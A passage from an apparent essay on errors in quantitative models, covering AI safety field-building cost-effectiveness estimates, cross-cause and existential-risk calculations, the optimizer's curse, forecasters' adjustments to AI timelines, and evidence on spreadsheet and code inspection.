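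The results depend most on how relevant each research topic is assumed to be. The modellers acknowledge that two plausible views of which topics are relevant could change a result more than a thousandfold. They illustrate this with an imaginary prize like the Trojan Detection Challenge, but for power aversion and with $15,000 less in awards. It produces 9,900 QARYs per million dollars, compared with 390 for the real prize. According to the text, the better topic increases the benefit tenfold, but in the table the increase is nearly nineteenfold, from 26 QARYs to 490. The table looks right, because moving 2% of research from topics with an average relevance of about 5 to one with a relevance of 100 raises average relevance by 1.9, while moving it to one with a relevance of 10 raises it by only 0.1.

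The center's staff set the relevance weights, and the center ran the three conference programmes at the top of the table. That is a conflict of interest, though the center also ran the summer course, which came second from last.

The discount rate mainly affects comparisons between students and professionals. An undergraduate may need eight years to finish a PhD. At the default rate, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now. For someone who thinks safety research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because better AI systems will be available to study, a year of research today is worth only 0.23 of a year done then. Switching from the default rate to this view raises the value of the student's future work, relative to work done today, about 26-fold.

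QARYs also give no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so the model can't compare a research course with a policy fellowship.

### What readers found in the field-building models

One reader of the code for the social event understood it to raise attendees' average relevance from 0.206 to 0.257, a 25% gain, equivalent to 103 people each gaining 0.2. That is about half a research year per attendee, which the reader found surprising for a party. The code also divided the total gain by 400 attendees, although its attendance figures averaged about 312. If the total was right, this error understates the event's benefit by 22%. The comment has no reply.

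A 22% error hardly matters when the relevance weights could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The more important doubt is whether the event changed anyone's research at all. When asked about this on another forum, the modellers said they had asked practitioners what participants would work on with and without each programme. The workshop had received about 107 papers. Practitioners expected it to bring about, on average, 0.05 papers with a relevance of 100, 0.25 with a relevance of 10, and six less relevant ones, most of which would have existed anyway. Weighted by relevance, about half of this effect comes from a one-in-twenty chance of a single paper with a relevance of 100.

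The same reply gives the papers' average relevance without the workshop as 3.41, but the shares it lists (3% of papers at 100, 30% at 10, 30% at 1 and most of the rest at 0.1) average about 6.3. Leaving out the top 3% gives roughly 3.3, so the calculation may have dropped that group. This probably has little effect on the result, because the model subtracts one scenario from the other and most of the baseline cancels out.

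The modellers added that the ranking depends little on these conversion estimates, because they differ only about twofold between programmes, while cost per participant differs about twentyfold. The reader who had asked objected that workshops might convert 100 times as many people as socials, or the reverse. This objection seems right, since nobody measured the conversions and the estimates are close because practitioners guessed similar numbers. The modellers recommend that future studies compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

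Another reader couldn't find one of the main assumptions in the code. In the write-up, the scientist in the comparison row has ten times average ability and moves from an irrelevant topic to one with a relevance of 10. That gives 100 QARYs, which discounting and productivity reduce to 84. Oliver Z, who advised on the project, confirmed the factor of ten for ability. But the reader found that every ability setting in the published files was one, and that average ability was also one when they ran the program. They asked where the ten came from, and nobody had answered by August 2026.

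The published 84 must include the extra factor, because relevance alone would give about 8.4. Perhaps the code applies the factor under another name, or the published files differ from the version that produced the table. Either way, the factor largely determines how the programmes compare with hiring someone. Without it, funding a scientist yields about 17 QARYs per million dollars, and the student group goes from slightly less cost-effective than the scientist to eight times as cost-effective. Even the summer course would then be more cost-effective than the scientist.

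The write-ups are also inconsistent about the scientist's research in the comparison, which is on anomaly detection in the introduction but on trojans in the two detailed studies. The code's front page, *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, listed only three saved changes in March 2025, so there is little sign of later corrections.

The unit is also easy to misuse. Someone evaluating AI Safety Camp, another training programme, used it and assumed that each new researcher would cost $30,000 and contribute ten time-discounted years, or 333 QARYs per million dollars. A commenter pointed out that at a 20% discount rate, even an endless career adds up to only five discounted years. The evaluator then recalculated with 4.5 years and counted only the half of participants who might become scientists, which cut the estimate by more than three quarters, to about 75.

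### A model that compares safety with everything else

It is harder to compare funding AI safety with funding other causes, such as malaria nets or better conditions for farmed chickens. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in November 2023 to make this comparison. Users enter a range for each parameter, and a Monte Carlo simulation calculates the benefit per $1,000 in equivalent years of healthy human life.

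For a project that reduces the risk of extinction, each run randomly determines whether a catastrophe happens and whether the project prevents it. In most runs the project makes no difference. If it prevents extinction, the model counts all the years of life that follow as its benefit, up to a cut-off of 1,000 years by default. A project can also cause an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. The default AI megaproject costs at least $8 billion and has a 3% chance of success. One commenter calculated that, after the model's other multipliers, this would cut existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%.

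When a user extends the cut-off, the result depends mostly on how long humanity's descendants survive and how fast they spread through space, and nobody has data on either. In the model, they spread equally in all directions at a constant speed, so the settled volume grows with the cube of both speed and time. Doubling the speed multiplies the number of lives by eight. Doubling the survival time multiplies the total years lived by about sixteen, because the population also lasts twice as long.

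When the model assumes a long future, the average result can change sign between simulations of 150,000 runs each. Suppose a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. It would matter in an average of 1.5 runs per simulation, and in about 22% of simulations it would matter in none. If the project backfires in one of the few runs where it matters, the average may be negative. Rethink Priorities found that the average stabilizes only after billions of runs. A commenter suggested calculating the small probability exactly and simulating only the value of survival, which would avoid most of the problem.

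Users soon found ordinary mistakes:

| What a user noticed | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Shrimp suffered for less than a second during slaughter | The team converted years to hours but missed one place, an 8,760-fold error | Fixed; the intended range was half a minute to 37 minutes |
| The median cost of a healthy year through cash transfers was $1.54, but 90% of results lay between $406 and $889 | Probably a label: 1.54 was the number of healthy years per $1,000 | The team planned to drop the confusing measure |
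| Cash transfers did about 1.7 times as much good as Rethink Priorities had earlier calculated from GiveWell's figures | Possibly dated inputs | The team called the values accurate only to roughly an order of magnitude |

The first two errors gave clearly impossible results, which is probably why users caught them quickly. A similar error in the speed of space settlement would be much harder to notice, because no value for it looks obviously wrong.

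Readers also disputed the defaults. One thought they undervalued work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10^20, but then conceded that the true ratio was much smaller because the model also omits the long-term effects of other charity. Another was surprised that preventing natural disasters scored about as well as AI safety. A member of the team replied that people should put "very little trust in the default parameters". The organisation had wanted to offer authoritative values, but its staff could not agree on them.

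One critic warned that many users would adopt the defaults anyway, and the team accepted this as fair. Nobody outside the team seems to have rebuilt the whole model. Michael Dickens, who had worked on the model as a contractor, later wrote code for more exact calculations in his spare time, but had not tried to run the model with it.

### Thorstad's three mistakes

The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave by far the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, argues that many calculations of the value of reducing existential risk have structural errors. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) describes three. Authors treat a cut in cumulative risk as if it were a cut in one period's risk, ignore the background risk from everything else that could end humanity, and neglect population dynamics.

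One estimate Thorstad criticizes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If Earth supports a billion people for a billion years, there will be 10^16 lives of a century each. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is equivalent to saving at least 100 million lives. The multiplication is right if the cut applies to the risk over the whole billion years. But a billion years is ten million centuries, and at a 10% risk per century, the chance of surviving them all is practically zero. Raising that chance by a millionth of a percentage point, to one in 100 million, would mean reducing the risk to about two in a million in every century, an enormous achievement that Bostrom's wording makes sound tiny.

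A more realistic project lowers the risk for this century only. If the risk stays at 10% per century, humanity survives nine more centuries on average. A project that cuts this century's risk by a hundredth, from 10% to 9.9%, raises that average to 9.01 centuries, a gain of about one year. Someone who ignores the later risks would multiply the cut of 0.1 percentage points by ten million centuries and get a gain of 10,000 centuries, which is a million times too high.

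Thorstad argues that such estimates often assume the human population will grow to fill the space available. Birth rates are falling in most countries, and many demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then decline. If the future population is smaller than the estimates assume, a project has fewer lives to save.

The usual reply is that risk may not stay at 10%. On this view, humanity is in a "time of perils", and if it survives, better technology and settlements on other planets will make extinction very unlikely. Even a modest chance of this restores most of the value. In the example, a 10% chance that the risk falls to almost nothing after this century makes the project worth about 1,000 centuries. One commenter on the Rethink Priorities model dismissed Thorstad's paper on these grounds, saying that the paper implicitly assigns an astronomically low probability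 to a lasting interstellar civilisation.

Another commenter replied that people notice the astronomical benefits but rarely consider that the probability of achieving them might be astronomically low. A future of 10^70 lives requires the risk per century to stay near 10^-60 if the population stays near today's size. People tend to give similar probabilities to futures of 10^50 and 10^70 lives because they can't picture either, but the larger one is vastly less likely under some common probability distributions. Thorstad has argued separately that the case for a time of perils is weak.

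Thorstad is right about the arithmetic. A model that multiplies this century's cut in risk by the value of an unlimited future leaves out the risk in later centuries, much as the estimate for the summer course left out the fact that some students would have entered the field anyway. Including later risk could lower the answer tenfold or a millionfold, depending on how safe the far future will be, and no data can settle that. Rethink Priorities' model includes it by letting users set the yearly risk for each later era, and assumes that a project affects risk for only a few decades. The model also assumes rapid growth through space, which is the kind of assumption that Thorstad's third point challenges.

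The assumed size of the future matters most when a donor compares AI safety with global health. It doesn't affect a funder's choice between two grants that reduce the same risk, because a larger future raises the value of both in the same proportion.

### GiveWell as a comparison

GiveWell's model of global health charities has been checked far more than either of these. It expresses each programme's benefit as a multiple of the benefit of giving the same money to poor households as cash. GiveWell mostly funds programmes above a set multiple, so an error in the model can directly change where money goes.

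GiveWell has also found serious errors in other people's models. In 2011 it checked an estimate that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per year of healthy life gained. The estimate came from a major reference work on health priorities, and donors had used it for years to argue for deworming. The spreadsheet behind it contained five errors, and correcting them raised the estimated cost almost a hundredfold, to $326.43.

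GiveWell keeps a public list of its own mistakes, and outsiders have found others. In 2022, researchers at the Happier Lives Institute pointed out that GiveWell's deworming model assumed the income gains from treatment would stay constant for decades, although the data suggested a decline. GiveWell accepted the point, and the critique helped prompt its prize contest for critics later that year. The model had been public for years, so structural errors can go unnoticed even under heavy scrutiny.

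Froolow rebuilt GiveWell's 2022 model and found few faulty formulas, but was much more critical of the model's design. Froolow objected that GiveWell did no formal uncertainty analysis, so readers couldn't tell how likely one charity was to be better than another. Such an analysis is routine in the drug industry.

GiveWell can also check its main inputs against large randomised trials that measured how bed nets and vitamin supplements affect deaths. No similar trial has measured how many researchers a conference party converts to AI safety work. Extra staff and public scrutiny could probably make an AI safety model's formulas as reliable as GiveWell's, but its results would still depend on guesses about conversions and relevance.

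### Has a model decided a grant?

No major AI safety funder has publicly described a grant that it made mainly because of a cost-effectiveness model. Neither Coefficient Giving nor the Long-Term Future Fund requires a full calculation for every grant. The centre that commissioned the field-building models says they assisted its evaluations. A reader asked whether the centre had changed its programmes as a result, but got no public answer. Rethink Priorities planned to use part of its model to choose its own research projects. It also reported that some organisations had looked closely at the model and discussed its implications, but would not give details.

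The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, comes closest to letting software allocate its grants. Its recommenders enter a curve for each applicant, showing how much good they expect the first dollar to do and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more. Software then simulates allocations in which each additional dollar goes to the applicant for whom the recommender values it most. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves, and the funders make the final decision.

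Suppose a recommender has $800,000 to divide between two groups. The first dollar is worth 10 points at one group and 5 at the other, and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily to zero at $1 million for both. The software gives the first group $600,000 and the second $200,000, because at those amounts another dollar is worth 4 points at either. If the recommender had entered 8 instead of 10 for the first group, that group would have received about $540,000. The 20% lower rating reduces the grant by only about 10%, so small mistakes in the ratings have a fairly small effect. But the value curves are judgments, and the calculation doesn't test whether an applicant will do any good.

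## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

Funders and policymakers usually have to act on an estimate before anyone has finished checking it. They can use probability theory to allow for undiscovered errors, both in risk estimates and in grant rankings. The calculations are short, but some of their inputs are at least as hard to estimate as the original number.

### When the argument behind a probability fails

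A risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. The report supplies P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. What a reader wants is P(X):

P(X) = P(A) × P(X|A) + P(¬A) × P(X|¬A)

Here ¬A means that the argument is unsound.

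Suppose a model puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, as Carlsmith's first estimate did, and a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is unsound. The reader then needs a separate estimate of the risk if the model is unsound. If that estimate is 20%, the overall risk is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 9.5%. If it is 1%, the overall risk is 3.8%. If it is also 5%, the overall risk stays at 5%, however unreliable the model is.

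Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong can move a moderate estimate up or down, depending on what the reader would believe without the model. A tiny estimate nearly always goes up, because almost any alternative is higher. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Estimates close to 100% nearly always go down, because almost any alternative is lower.

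Ord and colleagues expect the correction to change moderate risks very little, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%. That is about right for a careful scientific argument with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Models of AI risk are much less reliable, and in the first example above the correction nearly doubles the estimate.

Of the estimates in the reviews of Carlsmith's report, Thorstad's 0.00002% is the most sensitive to this kind of doubt. A 1% chance that the reasoning is unsound, with a 1% risk in that case, would raise it 500-fold, to 0.01%. But people who give a probability from judgment may already have allowed for being wrong, in which case applying the formula would count the same doubt twice. The formula therefore works best on a number that comes straight from a calculation.

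### How likely a flaw is

To estimate P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues split it into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model built on it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. Suppose the chances are 90%, 80% and 95%. Their product is 68%, so the chance that the argument is unsound is about 32%. Removing every calculation error would lower that only to 28%. Implementation errors are errors in the calculations, while structural errors are in the model or the theory, so checking a spreadsheet's cells won't find them.

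Records of past failures give a rough guide to the chance that a model is wrong. Journals retract about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite one of Panko's early summaries of spreadsheet audits, with an error rate of 88%. That figure is a poor estimate of the chance that a model is unsound, because many spreadsheet errors barely change the answer, and the output of a model with a small bug may still be close to the truth.

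The safety case for an American particle collider had a flaw that turned out to be harmless. In 1999 physicists calculated that the machine had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter that could consume the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the flaw. Observers exist only where their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at under one in a trillion per year.

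A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt, because the conclusion loses its support only if both fail. The safety report for a later collider used three arguments in sequence, each covering the case where the previous one was wrong. AI forecasters have had less success with this approach so far, because their methods tend to share authors and assumptions.

### The highest estimate is usually too high

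Ranking grants creates a bias even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three projects are equally good and each estimate has a typical error of one unit. A funder who picks the project with the highest estimate is picking the one with the most favorable error. On average, that estimate is 0.85 units above the truth.

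The bias shrinks when one project is better than the others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) explains that an error in their simulation, which Tim Nieman, a reader at a consulting firm, had pointed out, made the effect look too small. The average overestimate is 0.54 units rather than the 0.22 first reported when true values are one unit apart, and 0.21 rather than 0.05 when they are two units apart. The correction did not change the paper's main conclusion.

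The optimizer's curse is worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a funder choosing among 30 projects whose true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half have good evidence, with a typical estimation error of 50 lives, and half are speculative, with a typical error of 200. A funder who picks the highest estimate chooses a speculative project 93% of the time, and that choice is usually wrong. Ignoring the speculative projects would save nearly twice as many lives, even though they are just as good on average.

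That result assumes the true effects of both kinds of project vary by the same amount. If the true effects of speculative projects vary more, with some far better than any well-tested project, the funder should discount them less. Errors that affect every project in the same way do less harm, because they leave the ranking unchanged.

The optimizer's curse is likely to be strong in the Center for AI Safety's comparison of field-building programmes, because the results vary enormously and rest on guesses about how many people changed their research. The conference party ranked first may well be a good use of money, but its true lead is probably much smaller than the table shows.

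### Shrinking a hundredfold claim

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes how good such projects usually are before anyone looks at the estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the more weight the prior gets. If s is the spread of true values (their standard deviation) and e is the typical error of the estimate, the weight on the estimate is

w = s² / (s² + e²)

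and the prior gets the rest. This version assumes that both the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

Grants differ by multiples, so it helps to score them in powers of ten, where 0 means as good as a typical grant, 1 means ten times as good and 2 means a hundred times as good. Suppose true values have a spread of 0.5, so that about two thirds of grants are within a factor of three of the typical one. Suppose also that a model's estimate for a new grant is 2, with an error of 1, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The weight on the estimate is 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1²), or 0.2. The adjusted value is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and 10^0.4 is about 2.5, so the grant is probably about 2.5 times as good as a typical one, rather than 100 times.

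| Spread of true values | Error of the estimate | Weight on the estimate | "100 times better" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6% | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 10 times |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | 80% | 40 times |

A grant with a lower estimate can rank higher if the evidence for it is better. With the same prior, a careful study's estimate of five times the typical value, with an error of 0.25, shrinks to 3.6 times, and that grant ranks above the "100 times" grant. This ranking uses medians. The average value of the "100 times" grant is higher than its median, at 4.3 times the typical grant, because a few of the possible outcomes are very good.

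GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky applied this reasoning to charity in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the essay. Karnofsky compared a new restaurant that averages five stars over three reviews with an older one that averages 4.75 over 200. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more, but a donor who ranks charities only by estimated value is in effect choosing the new one.

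Karnofsky also objected to the flat discounts that people apply when an estimate looks too good. In 2010 Will Crouch of the donor group Giving What We Can defended a deworming charity by arguing that, even if 26% of its spending achieved nothing, a year of healthy life would cost about $4.60 instead of $3.40. This allowance was far too small, because the $3.40 figure was the faulty one that GiveWell later found to be almost 100 times too low.

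### Ord and Karnofsky disagree about extreme claims

In Karnofsky's version, a larger claimed benefit can have a lower adjusted value. X is the claimed benefit on an ordinary scale, where 1 is the spread of what one's actions usually achieve. If the estimate's error is as large as X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 is then adjusted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to 0.001.

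Ord and colleagues' formula, by contrast, still raises the one in a billion risk about a hundredfold after they allow for a 90% chance that their own method is wrong. In the comments under the essay, Karnofsky gave this as an example of an approach he opposes. He argued that if a reader assigns a fixed chance, even 0.01%, that an argument is right, a claimed value of X counts for at least 0.0001X, so anyone can win the argument by making X large enough. Ord replied that the method is consistent with Bayesian reasoning but doesn't assume a normal or log-normal prior, because neither fits cases like these.

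The disagreement is about how rare extreme outcomes are. A normal distribution makes values far from the average practically impossible, so a rough estimate can't make them believable. If extreme outcomes are merely rare, the same estimate should change our beliefs much more. No record of ordinary grants can show which assumption is right for a project that might prevent human extinction.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the problem doesn't arise for AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". That is a good answer for deciding whether to take the risk seriously, but it helps a funder less, because a single grant may have only a one in 100,000 chance of preventing disaster even if the risk is 10%.

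### Nobody has measured the prior

To use the Bayesian correction properly, a funder needs to know how much grants really differ and how large past errors were. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that such data rarely exist, so the correction replaces a hard problem with a simple method that people lack the data to use. The essay objects in particular to treating ignorance as a probability distribution, for instance by calling every outcome equally likely.

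Karnofsky had conceded much of this. A prior for a deworming charity could come from other deworming charities, from health charities or from all charitable spending, and nobody knows the average for any of these groups. Even a website that ranks beers, with millions of reviews, had to choose how strongly to pull new beers towards the average, and changing that setting changed its rankings dramatically. So Karnofsky preferred to make the adjustment by judgment. Coverage Critic replied that this is ordinary critical thinking, and that calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

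Titotal points out that the curse also affects judgment, because any ranking that contains errors, including one based on gut feeling, will favour overestimated options. But a badly chosen correction adds new errors. GiveWell applies no general correction for the curse and believes its close scrutiny of top charities already reduces it. It does discount particular results, such as the main deworming finding, which it multiplies by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. Titotal doubts this is enough, since GiveWell still seems to assess each programme separately, without allowing for the effect of choosing among them.

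These objections are strong against the precise answer of 2.5, but not against reducing the claim. Every row of the table shrinks it, and the shrinkage is small only when the estimate's error is small compared with the real differences between grants. An AI safety funder who can't defend any particular prior can still demand better evidence for a very high estimate than for a modest one. The forum version of *The best cause will disappoint you* quotes a cruder rule that caps the influence of any single argument, so that a shaky claim of "100,000 times better" counts no more than a shaky claim of ten times better.

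### How forecasters adjust their dates

AI forecasters make their allowances by judgment and publish the result beside the model's output. The AI Futures Project's forecasts give the clearest examples.

| Forecast | Model's output | Forecaster's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025: median for a superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, December 2025: median for an Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid 2032 |
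| Lifland, December 2025: superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder | 43% | 60% |
| Halstead, August 2026: Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
| Halstead, August 2026: Automated Coder by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |

Lifland's later dates mainly allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, thought the model was too confident and moved probability from the near future to the years after 2035. Ord and colleagues' formula reproduces these numbers if we assume a 25% chance that the model is unsound and, if it is, a 30% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 and 50% by 2035. Halstead didn't derive his numbers this way, but the formula replaces a vague adjustment with specific figures that others can dispute.

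One reason to expect unknown mistakes to make forecast dates too early is that modellers tend to forget steps that take time. Until August, the AI Futures Project's model left out the time needed to retrain AI systems after each improvement in algorithms, which made the later stages of progress too fast. The group thinks there may be similar omissions. Halstead allowed for them by giving each simulation a 25% chance of including a rule that the later stages take at least six months.

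But models can also leave out things that speed up progress. Lifland raised his estimate of the chance of a quick move to superintelligence because the model left out AI's effect on the design and production of computer hardware. He gave this known omission more weight than his general expectation that unknown problems would slow progress.

Kokotajlo adjusted much less. In December 2025 the model's dates were later than he intuitively expected, and he mostly followed the model because he thought his intuition was probably wrong. He then moved his forecast earlier again in response to evidence from 2026.

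An adjustment can also go in the right direction and still be too small. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The measurement's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra's conclusion didn't depend on the exact figure.

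### Whether to use a model that is probably flawed

Defenders of explicit models argue that critics can correct them. The AI Futures Project lets readers replace its guesses with their own on a website, and says that writing a model down shows readers which trends and arguments drive its views. The group also finds that modelling helps it decide which arguments matter most. Its best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. A stranger could find the bug in the AI 2027 program, and a reader could find the error in Smith and Winkler's simulation, because both contained definite calculations to check, which a hunch lacks.

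*Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that people often can't avoid rough numbers. When doing nothing is one of the choices, a decision-maker who rejects every imprecise probability still relies on an unstated view of the risk.

Amodei wrote in 2011 that the language of expected values has a "dangerously seductive quality", because the caveats seem to vanish once there are figures on the page. He thought rough calculations were useful, especially for flagging possible problems, but rarely decisive. He expected a detailed model of a distant, poorly understood danger to offer little insight and probably be wrong. Karnofsky preferred an openly stated intuition to a formula that readers can check but that leaves out most of what its author knows.

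Another commenter, Jonah S, answered that the true value of different projects may vary by many orders of magnitude, and that intuition alone often fails to reflect such differences. He thought explicit calculation would be especially useful for choosing between ways to reduce global catastrophic risks.

The defenders have the better case for publishing models, but publishing helps correct mistakes only if somebody reads the code and the correction reaches the people who saw the first number. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks, and the group didn't publish its corrected, much lower probability until months later.

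Much of the critics' concern is that readers will treat a model's output as its author's considered belief. Lifland and Halstead reduce that danger by publishing both the model's raw dates and their own adjusted ones, and the gap between the two shows how far they distrust the model. Once an Automated Coder arrives, readers can also check whether the adjusted dates were closer than the raw ones. Cost-effectiveness modellers could keep the same kind of record.

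## Review by people: inspection, rebuilding and outside critics

A team can have people look for errors in a model, as well as allowing for undiscovered ones. Reading the model line by line has the best evidence, because researchers have run experiments on it since the 1970s. The case for rebuilding a model from scratch, or for paying outsiders to criticise it, rests on individual examples. Governments and bank regulators have formal rules for checking models, but there is little sign that anyone has measured what those rules achieve.

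### What a lone reader finds

People who check a program alone usually miss most of its errors. Drawing on seven papers about software, Panko estimates that they find 20% to 40%. People checking spreadsheets do better, finding 60% on average in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. That rate may be hard to match on a model in real use, since the files in experiments are usually simpler.

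Detection rates also differ widely between errors, which the average doesn't show. Anderson (2004) had experienced developers look for 14 errors in one spreadsheet. For three of the errors, fewer than 10% of the developers noticed anything wrong, and for half of the 14, fewer than 40% did. More than 40% of the developers missed even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14. Panko reports that readers find close to 90% of errors only when the errors are typing or pointing mistakes in short formulas. They find far fewer logic errors and omissions, such as the missing row in the invented summer course.

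Experience with spreadsheets doesn't seem to help people much in finding errors. In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, participants found 56% of the errors on average. Accountants found slightly more than business students, while experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than beginners but found no more errors. In a later experiment by Galletta's group, people who could see the formulas did no better than people who saw only the numbers.

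Many reviewers only check whether the results seem reasonable. Panko calls this a "whiskey cure", after the saying that whiskey is the most popular cold remedy that doesn't work. He thinks it is a sensible first step, but found no evidence that it removes many errors or catches the most serious ones.

### Code inspection step by step

In a code inspection, several people read a whole program line by line, or a whole spreadsheet cell by cell. Michael Fagan developed the method at IBM in the 1970s. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, recommends it for spreadsheets and describes seven steps:

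1. **Planning.** A moderator prepares the material, recruits three or four people, including the author, and schedules the meetings.
2. **Overview.** The team meets to learn what the program is for and how the inspection will work.
3. **Preparation.** Each inspector studies the program alone. Fagan wanted inspectors only to understand it at this stage, but in many later versions they also look for errors.
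4. **Inspection meeting.** One person paraphrases the logic piece by piece, the others point out errors, and a recorder writes them down. Nobody discusses how to fix them.
5. **Process improvement.** The team records the time spent and the number and severity of the errors, so that it can plan the next inspection better.
6. **Rework.** The author corrects the program.
7. **Follow-up.** Someone checks the corrections.

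The overview matters because formulas can be hard to understand without one. When Hendry and Green asked ten developers to walk them through their own spreadsheets, the developers had trouble explaining some parts.

Inspectors also have to read slowly. Panko suggests 100 to 200 lines an hour for at most two hours, which limits an inspection to one module of a large program. Basili and Perricone reported that inspectors reading 50 lines an hour found errors in 1.6% of lines, while those reading 200 found them in 0.6%. Russell's figures fall from 3.7% at 150 lines an hour to 0.8% at 750. Both sets of figures appear to come from records of ordinary projects, so inspectors may have found fewer errors at higher speeds partly because clean, simple code is faster to read.

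The evidence on team size is mixed. In Weller's data, teams of four found errors in 2.8% of lines and teams of three in 1.8%. But when Porter and colleagues varied the number of reviewers in a large software project, they found no significant effect. The code and the individual reviewers explained far more of the variation.

Panko estimates that a full team inspection finds 60% to 80% of the errors. Professional programmers make errors in 2% to 5% of lines, and they can cut that rate to between 0.1% and 0.3% with several rounds of inspection and other tests.

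In the best-known inspection of a working spreadsheet, NYNEX, an American telephone company, had a capital budgeting model checked before putting it into use. Hicks reported the results to Panko in 1995. A team of three inspected each of the six main modules and could question the developer. The inspectors studied one cell in each column closely, checked its neighbours for consistency, and ran test data through some parts. They found errors in 1.2% of the model's 3,856 cells, or about 46. *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (Rittweger and Langan, 2010) reports that a single omission would have made a figure wrong by more than $1 billion.

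If the NYNEX teams found 60% to 80% of the errors, they missed between 12 and 31, but the true number is unknown. The case covers one spreadsheet and has no comparison, so it can't show how much the formal procedure added to careful reading.

### Reading separately, then pooling

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had sixty students each inspect a spreadsheet containing eight planted errors, then meet in groups of three to inspect it again. Individuals found 63% of the errors on average, and the groups found 83%. The gain was largest for the errors that individuals had most trouble finding.

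But the groups found no new errors when they met. They only combined what their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found alone. Panko asks whether the meeting is necessary, though his later recommendations keep it.

Three readers also find fewer errors together than their individual success rates suggest. If each has a 63% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, all three will miss it only 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), so together they should find 95% of errors. The groups found 83%, most likely because some errors are hard for everyone to find. In Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment with program code, individuals found 23% of the errors, so by the same calculation groups of three should have found 54%, but they found 44%.

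Other software research also supports separate reading. Porter and Johnson found in 1997 that inspection meetings were neither more nor less effective than individuals doing the same kind of work. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978), Myers had 59 highly experienced professionals test a small program in seven ways. The most effective methods, judged by both errors found and cost, used pairs who tested separately and then pooled their findings. Myers also found enormous differences between individuals, which is a reason not to depend on one reviewer.

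A meeting can still help a team separate real errors from false alarms, as the interviews with developers did in the audit of 25 business spreadsheets.

Keeping separate lists also lets a team estimate how many errors remain. Suppose one reader finds six errors, another finds five, and three errors are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's errors, so that reader probably finds about half of all errors. Finding five therefore suggests a total of about ten. Together the readers have found eight different errors, which leaves about two. The estimate will be too low if both readers tend to miss the same hard errors, as people usually do. Panko notes that none of the audits of working spreadsheets had several inspectors report separately, so nobody could make this estimate for them.

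### The missing evidence against pairs

An article in CompAct (2008), a newsletter for actuaries, says that groups of four improve the detection of spreadsheet errors by two thirds and that pairs bring no significant improvement. The figures match those from an experiment in Panko and Halverson (1996), *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, but the business students in that experiment were building a financial forecast from a written problem. None of the groups reviewed a finished spreadsheet.

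| Who built the model | Number of models | Cells with errors | Models with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates alone | 42 | 5.6% | 79% |
| Undergraduates in pairs | 23 | 3.8% | 78% |
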